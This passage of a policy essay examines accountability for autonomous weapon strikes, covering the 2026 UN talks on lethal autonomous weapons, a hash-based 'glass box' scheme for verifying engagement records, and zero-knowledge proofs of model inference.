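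Now suppose the drones are one-way weapons working under jamming, and 80 per cent of their records are lost for innocent reasons. That removes 800 records, including 80 of wrongful strikes. If the force destroys the remaining 20 records of wrongful strikes, 820 are missing and 100 of those concern wrongful strikes. The chance that a missing record concerns a wrongful strike is back to 12 per cent. An auditor should worry about a missing record from a ship's gun, but can infer very little from one missing from a cheap attack drone near the front, and a dishonest force could rely on that.

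American federal courts have a partial remedy in civil cases, where a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. But the judge must first find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, and the officer who watched Talon Anvil's videos suspected intent only after seeing dozens of them. A law could drop the intent requirement for weapons whose recorders should survive, so that the force using them would have to explain every gap. The same rule would penalise forces for records lost to enemy jamming if it covered weapons that destroy themselves.

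### What states have agreed

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, draft of 18 December) has one paragraph on investigations, which says that states must have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and responding to incidents that may violate the law of war. The draft does not require weapons to record anything or states to release anything, and it does not say who should receive the reports. The duty also applies only to possible violations, so a force that had listed the man with the pipe as a fighter could overlook him.

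An earlier draft came closer to requiring a record. Under that draft, states would ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore this phrase in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that other participants in the same January consultation also complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The old phrase would have helped outsiders modestly at best, because the people responsible for using a weapon are often the ones an investigation has to examine.

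The draft of July 2026 restored traceability, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. At their last session, at the end of August, the experts disagreed about what the word meant. The British delegate said that it generally concerns reconstructing the life cycle, data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, not tracing a weapon to an accountable person, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). She considered this so close to explainability that the text could use that word instead.

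A manufacturer can explain how a classifier works without having kept any images from an attack, but reconstructing an engagement requires stored data. Traceability, as Britain used the word, was the closest of the terms under discussion to a duty to keep engagement records. Mexico and Peru wanted to retain the term.

Delegates also argued about whether investigations were a state's own business. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" and refer only to effective mechanisms. Ukraine said that the duty to suppress and investigate violations was not exclusively a matter for the state concerned, while Mozambique preferred to let each state decide how to carry out that duty. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft that followed Mozambique's view rather than Ukraine's. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the paragraph,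 evidently the one on investigations, now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

The parties reached consensus on a final text on the night of 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the draft.

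*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post report on how this happened. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, rewrote the text faster than smaller delegations could follow. They also removed a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) places the rewriting in the final 15 hours of the talks.

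Türkiye's delegate said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. This need not rule out replay, because an auditor can run a compiled program without seeing its source code. But a manufacturer could call the compiled program proprietary too.

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, shows how states understood what they had agreed. In den Bosch said the report's elements included measures on responsibility and accountability. France listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects still missing. Neither mentioned a duty to record attacks or disclose the records. The United States suggested that states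 voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, and called this a transparency measure. Such an exchange could reveal useful details of policy, such as how long forces keep their records, but a state could take part for years without discussing any particular attack.

The convention's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. The conference therefore decided nothing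 about engagement records, and either Russia or the United States can veto a later proposal to require them.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did so with the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties require parties to report regularly on matters such as stockpiles and their destruction. According to Acheson, one participant in the January consultation complained that the draft had borrowed a paragraph from the cluster munitions treaty but left out its reporting and transparency duties. Those duties are a precedent for compulsory disclosure about weapons, though not about individual attacks. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

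## Checking a record that stays secret

A state that keeps an engagement record secret can still let outsiders confirm later that nobody has changed it. To do this it uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. If outsiders get the hash soon after an attack and the file a year later, they can recalculate the hash and see whether the two match.

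Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using hashes to police a ban on autonomous weapons. The ban would still allow remotely operated weapons, but a state might make a remotely operated drone autonomous by changing a software setting. They thought inspectors could never be sure that a drone had no hidden autonomous mode, so they proposed checking after an attack that a human had commanded it.

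### The glass box

Under the scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, a check would have five steps:

1. The control station records the attack, including what the operator saw and did. The state keeps this record.
2. A device at the station calculates the record's hash and stores it with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may study the design of its hardware and software.
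3. Inspectors from an international treaty body visit periodically, make sure that the box works and copy its hashes. In the 2024 version, stations can also send their hashes to a national server, and the treaty body can download them from there.
4. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body asks for the full records of certain attacks. Altmann expects the delay to be not much longer than a year.
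5. The state hands over those records, and the treaty body recalculates their hashes and compares them with the ones it holds.

The treaty body could choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann's examples are a weapon that reacts faster than a human could and a swarm that splits into more groups than the state could plausibly have operators for.

A second glass box would sit on the weapon, which the state would have to register with the treaty body. This box would detect the shot, record the time and store a hash of the weapon's data. Straight after the attack, the station would send its hash and time stamp to the weapon's box. The command can have caused the shot only if it came first. If the weapon's box holds the station's hash, the station and the weapon were in contact at the time.

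The time check needs accurate clocks. Suppose an operator gives the command at exactly 12:00:00 and the weapon fires 0.4 seconds later. If the weapon's clock is half a second slow, its box will record the shot at 11:59:59.9, before the command, and a legal attack will look autonomous.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove which person gave a command. They suggest that the operator and the commander each carry a physical key that the weapon needs to work, and that the record include the keys' codes. The codes would still not prove who used the keys, because a colleague could borrow one.

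Altmann proposes that a weapon destroyed in its own attack first send its data to the control station, which would calculate and store both hashes. This weakens the check because the second hash no longer comes from a separate device that inspectors can examine. A state that had tampered with the station could therefore forge both hashes.

The hashes need little storage. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, and a time stamp might add 8. At that size, the hashes for all 819,737 drone hits that Ukraine counted in 2025 would take up about 33 MB, less than half a second of the invented drone's raw video.

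### Adapting the scheme to autonomous attacks

If the drone that killed the man with the pipe had carried a glass box, inspectors would have found no command in it. Under a ban, the lack of a command would be a violation, but the inspectors would have learned nothing about whether the man was a fighter.

To show that its autonomous attacks were correct, a force would have to rely mainly on the box on the drone, because the station has no attack command to record. That box would have to seal the images, labels and scores. Comparing the station's times with the weapon's would no longer serve a purpose. The force should also seal the classifier and the flight software before takeoff, so that a later replay uses the versions that flew.

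Hashing the commander's record before launch may be the most useful addition. If the commander wrote down the intelligence on the village and the reasons for the 0.90 threshold, a time-stamped hash would show that those reasons were written before the death. This takes almost no time or money, and it works even if the drone doesn't come back.

Hashes are of little use when a drone's memory is destroyed as it explodes. The drone could send a 32-byte hash over a weak backup link in about a fortieth of a second, but nobody can recover the destroyed record from it. The hash would show only that the drone had attacked something at that moment, although the force could then no longer simply list the drone as lost.

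The treaty body would also need investigators to visit the village and find out what the man was carrying, because comparing hashes by computer wouldn't show that.

The ban that Gubrud and Altmann want would still allow a few autonomous attacks, because it would exempt guns that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision. In 2024 Altmann still listed the inclusion of these guns as one of the scheme's unsolved problems.

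### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, the treaty body can be practically certain that nobody has altered the file since the box sealed it. But even an honest force will fail the test if it seals its raw video and later keeps only the compressed copy, because the compressed copy is a different file. To avoid this, the force would have to seal both versions separately.

A match does not show that the file was accurate when the box sealed it. Video of the decoy tanks Yugoslavia used in Kosovo would have appeared to show real tanks, and the sealed file would still have matched. A state could also feed the box false data, for example by playing an old recording of an operator's hands while a drone attacked by itself. Cameras that add a digital signature to every frame would make this harder, though someone could still point such a camera at a screen playing false footage.

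A matching hash also does not show that the record is complete, because the box seals only the data it receives. If the recording starts ten seconds before the shot, and the operator saw children fifteen seconds before the shot, the hash will still match even though the children are missing from the record.

Finally, a weapon without a glass box leaves no hash. Registration covers only the weapons a state declares, and a workshop that assembles thousands of small drones could easily leave some off the list.

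Outsiders can sometimes find such gaps. If a family reports that a drone killed a man at noon and the treaty body has no hash from around then, the state would have to explain why. Inspectors could also count ammunition. If a unit has received 1,000 missiles and has 50 left, but its boxes recorded only 900 shots, 50 missiles are unaccounted for. Some may have been lost in a fire or a crash, but the state would have to say so.

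### Chained hashes

A force that gained access to a glass box might try to delete an entry before inspectors copied it. Engineers can make this harder by linking the entries in a chain. The box calculates each new hash from the new record together with the previous hash:

hash 58 = hash of (record 58 + hash 57)

Suppose the chain has 100 entries and someone removes number 57. Hash 58 depended on hash 57, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find an error at entry 58. To hide the deletion, the force would have to recalculate every hash from 58 to 100. It could do that in seconds, but the new chain would end in a different value, which the treaty body would notice if it already held the original hash 100.

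A chain therefore protects everything up to the last hash that outsiders hold. A force that can break into the box could rewrite up to six months of entries if inspectors come twice a year, but less than a day's entries if the station sends out its latest hash every evening.

The nightly hash also improves secrecy. An enemy who stole the treaty body's database couldn't read the hashes, but the time stamps beside them would show how often each station attacked and when. The thief would therefore find more than the gibberish Gubrud and Altmann predict. With a chain, the station can send one hash each evening, however many attacks it has made, and hand over the individual entries once they are out of date.

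Deleting the newest entries is harder to detect, because what remains is a valid, shorter chain. The box can make such deletions easier to notice by adding an entry every hour, even if the weapon has not fired, so that any hour without an entry is noticeable.

If British military police had held hashes of the files on the special forces server, they could have shown that particular files were missing after the deletion, but they would have needed a backup to show what those files contained.

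### How many records to check

The treaty body can't examine everything, so it would draw a sample. Suppose it holds hashes for 1,000 records, and the state has lost or falsified 20 of the records. The treaty body asks for 100, chosen at random. The state escapes only if all 20 bad records are among the 900 that the treaty body does not pick. The chance of this is 900 in 1,000 for the first bad record, then 899 in 999 for the next, and so on for all 20:

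(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12

The treaty body therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record. The chance depends heavily on how many there are:

| Bad records among 1,000 | Chance of finding one in 50 checks | In 100 checks | In 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% | 99% |

A random sample works well against a force that routinely falsifies records. The sample must be drawn after the state has handed over the hashes, and the state must not be able to predict or influence the draw. Random sampling will usually miss a single notorious attack that a force wants to hide, so the treaty body also needs the power to demand the record of a particular attack.

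These figures depend on the treaty body recognising any bad record it examines. It can easily tell if a record is missing or its hash doesn't match, but a record that was false when the box sealed it will pass, and so will an accurate record of a wrongful engagement.

### Revealing part of a record

Under Altmann's scheme, the state eventually shows the treaty body each chosen record in full. A year's delay protects a unit's position, but it may not protect a classifier that stays in service for a decade.

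Gubrud and Altmann wanted a state to be able to reveal selected details of a record. If the state made a single hash of the whole file, the treaty body would need the whole file to check it. Instead, the state can hash each part of the record separately and then hash the list of those hashes. It can later reveal the time and position, for example, along with the hashes of the other parts. The treaty body can then hash the revealed parts and check that the complete list produces the sealed hash.

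Each part also needs a long random number mixed in before hashing. Otherwise outsiders could guess the short parts. A confidence score from 0.00 to 1.00 has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash all 101 and see which one matched.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can show that a sealed AI model gave a stated output for a sealed input, while keeping both the model and the input secret. *zkComposer* (2026) describes this for a company that wants to prove to a customer which model answered a question. With a weapon, the force would have to convince the treaty body.

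The force first seals the classifier's weights and the image. It then runs the classifier again, and saves and seals every intermediate number. These numbers must satisfy a huge set of equations. For example, each total in the calculation must equal the sum of its parts.

The proof system combines the equations into polynomials, so the treaty body does not have to check them one by one. If any equation is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker compares them at one point chosen at random from a billion, a false calculation will pass at most one time in a million, and real systems choose from far more points. Random numbers added to the calculation hide the true values. In practice, the point usually comes from a hash of what the force has already sealed, so anyone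 can check the finished proof later without having to trust a person to choose the point.

With such a proof, the force could show that classifier 17 gave the sealed picture of the man on the roof a score of at least 0.90, without revealing the picture, the weights or the exact score. The treaty body would then know that the drone had obeyed that part of its release rule. The proof would be valid even though the man was carrying a pipe, because it would establish only what the classifier scored, not whether the classifier was right.

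### How long the proofs take

Creating these proofs takes much longer than running the model. The table gives some recent times. Both figures for 2025 come from *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), the nanoGPT figure from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), and the other two from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Year | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
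|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ResNet-50, an image classifier | 26 million | One image | 6,270 seconds |
| 2025 | Llama-2-7B, a language model | 7 billion | One run | 2,646 seconds |
| 2026 | nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | One run, on a laptop | 14 seconds |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, a language model | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, a language model | 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds |

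The last result comes from FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced in November. The 9 seconds are an average, because the system proves 24 passages at a time on one graphics chip. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times, relative to running the model alone. In *zkComposer*'s measurements, an older system took 147.7 seconds to prove an output that the model had generated in less than a tenth of a second, an overhead of about 1,560 times.

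The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, by contrast, hides the weights.

ResNet-50 is the closest of these models to a drone's classifier, and it takes the longest of any in the table. An image classifier applies the same weights at thousands of positions in a picture, so it does a lot of computation for its size. ResNet-50 normally works on images of only 224 by 224 pixels. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, one of the invented drone's 960 by 540 frames would take about 18 hours, and the three-second track of the man would take more than two months.

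The newer systems suggest this will improve. ResNet-50, an image model, needs about 4 billion multiplications per image, while Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, needs roughly 130 trillion for 4,096 tokens. A system as efficient as Solberg's could plausibly prove an image model's computation on a small image in seconds, but someone would have to build it, because Solberg's and Anthropic's systems are for language models.

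Speed matters less for an audit than for a commercial service. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), which assesses methods for governing AI, concluded that zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models still needed research because their overhead was far too high for commercial use. A company would have to prove millions of answers a day, but a treaty body might want proofs for only 100 attacks a year and could wait a week for each.

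Most of these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while classifiers often use decimals. Engineers therefore build a whole-number version of the model, whose outputs sometimes differ from the original's. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof covers the substitute rather than the model that actually ran.

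A weapon's designers could avoid this by putting the whole-number version on the drone. Many small devices already run such versions to save power. Exact replay would also become easier, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. The force would have to accept any loss of accuracy and run all its tests on that version.

Song's own system works with the original model and checks a random selection of its calculations. But at the default settings, slightly less than half of the computation could be wrong without the checker noticing. That may be enough for a customer who suspects a company of swapping in a cheaper model, but not for an auditor of a weapon, because a single altered score may have made the drone fire.

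*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes a fraction of a second for a model on which an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, which a military would be reluctant to hand over.

A force could instead use a chip that signs a statement about which software it ran. Song points out that this only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Russia would be unlikely to accept a statement signed by an American chip about an American drone.

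### Whether states would accept inspectors

Altmann thinks the technical obstacles are small because software for calculating hashes is widely used. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. He thinks the main problem is political will.

Altmann's cost estimate fits a Predator better than a drone that costs several hundred dollars. A tamper-resistant box with its own clock might cost as much as the drone, and a force would need one for every drone and every control station, including those in cellars near the front. Altmann also acknowledges that researchers have yet to build and test the boxes or study systematically how a state might cheat.

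He suggests that governments test the equipment together, as they have done in nuclear disarmament. One of his models is the Trilateral Initiative. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would show inspectors whether a closed container held weapons plutonium, without revealing the secret measurements. They built prototypes but never put the system into service. Each side had to believe that the other had not tampered with the device, and a glass box would raise the same difficulty.

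Altmann quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as calling arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although the commission also wanted research into verification methods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) warn that inspections may reveal a weapon's weaknesses to a rival, and that a state can update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. They consider intrusive inspections "a weak solution" unless states solve the second problem.

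Gubrud and Altmann agree that inspecting software is futile, so they would check attacks instead. Their scheme deals fairly well with the fear of exposure, since inspectors see only hashes at first and old records later, and zero-knowledge proofs could let them see even less. It does less about updates, because inspectors who examine a glass box in March have to trust that the drone can't fire without it in April. Scharre and Lamberth mention continuous monitoring and functions built into the hardware as possible answers. They also suggest that states could restrict things outsiders can observe, for example by banning all small armed drones, whether or not a human controls them. Few states that rely on such drones would agree to that now.

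States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and inspectors from the other side did the same at a factory in Utah. But Wan and colleagues, who analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The missile treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

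Wan and colleagues think the most durable inspections began when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. An extra drone with an autonomous mode is a much smaller threat than a hidden nuclear missile, which could destroy a city, so states have less reason to let inspectors in. Inspectors would also have far more places to check.

Verification may not always be necessary. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But these bans are probably poor precedents for autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will restrain it, and a drone that keeps working under jamming is far more useful to an army than a blinding laser.

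There is also no ban to verify, and the Geneva talks on a possible accord may run until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm that a recording is authentic when asked.

A state could start on its own by publishing one chained hash every evening, which would reveal no secrets. If it later released the video of a disputed attack, anyone could confirm that the file existed on the day of the attack and hadn't been edited since. This check is becoming more valuable as AI makes convincing fake video easy to produce. But the state could still release only the videos that suited it, because publishing a hash doesn't oblige anyone to release the file.

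A national court or parliamentary committee with the power to demand any record on the list could close that gap without a foreign inspector. It could draw its own random sample and read the classified parts in private. Relatives in another country would still have to trust an institution of the state that carried out the attack, but they would no longer depend only on the word of the unit that launched the drone.
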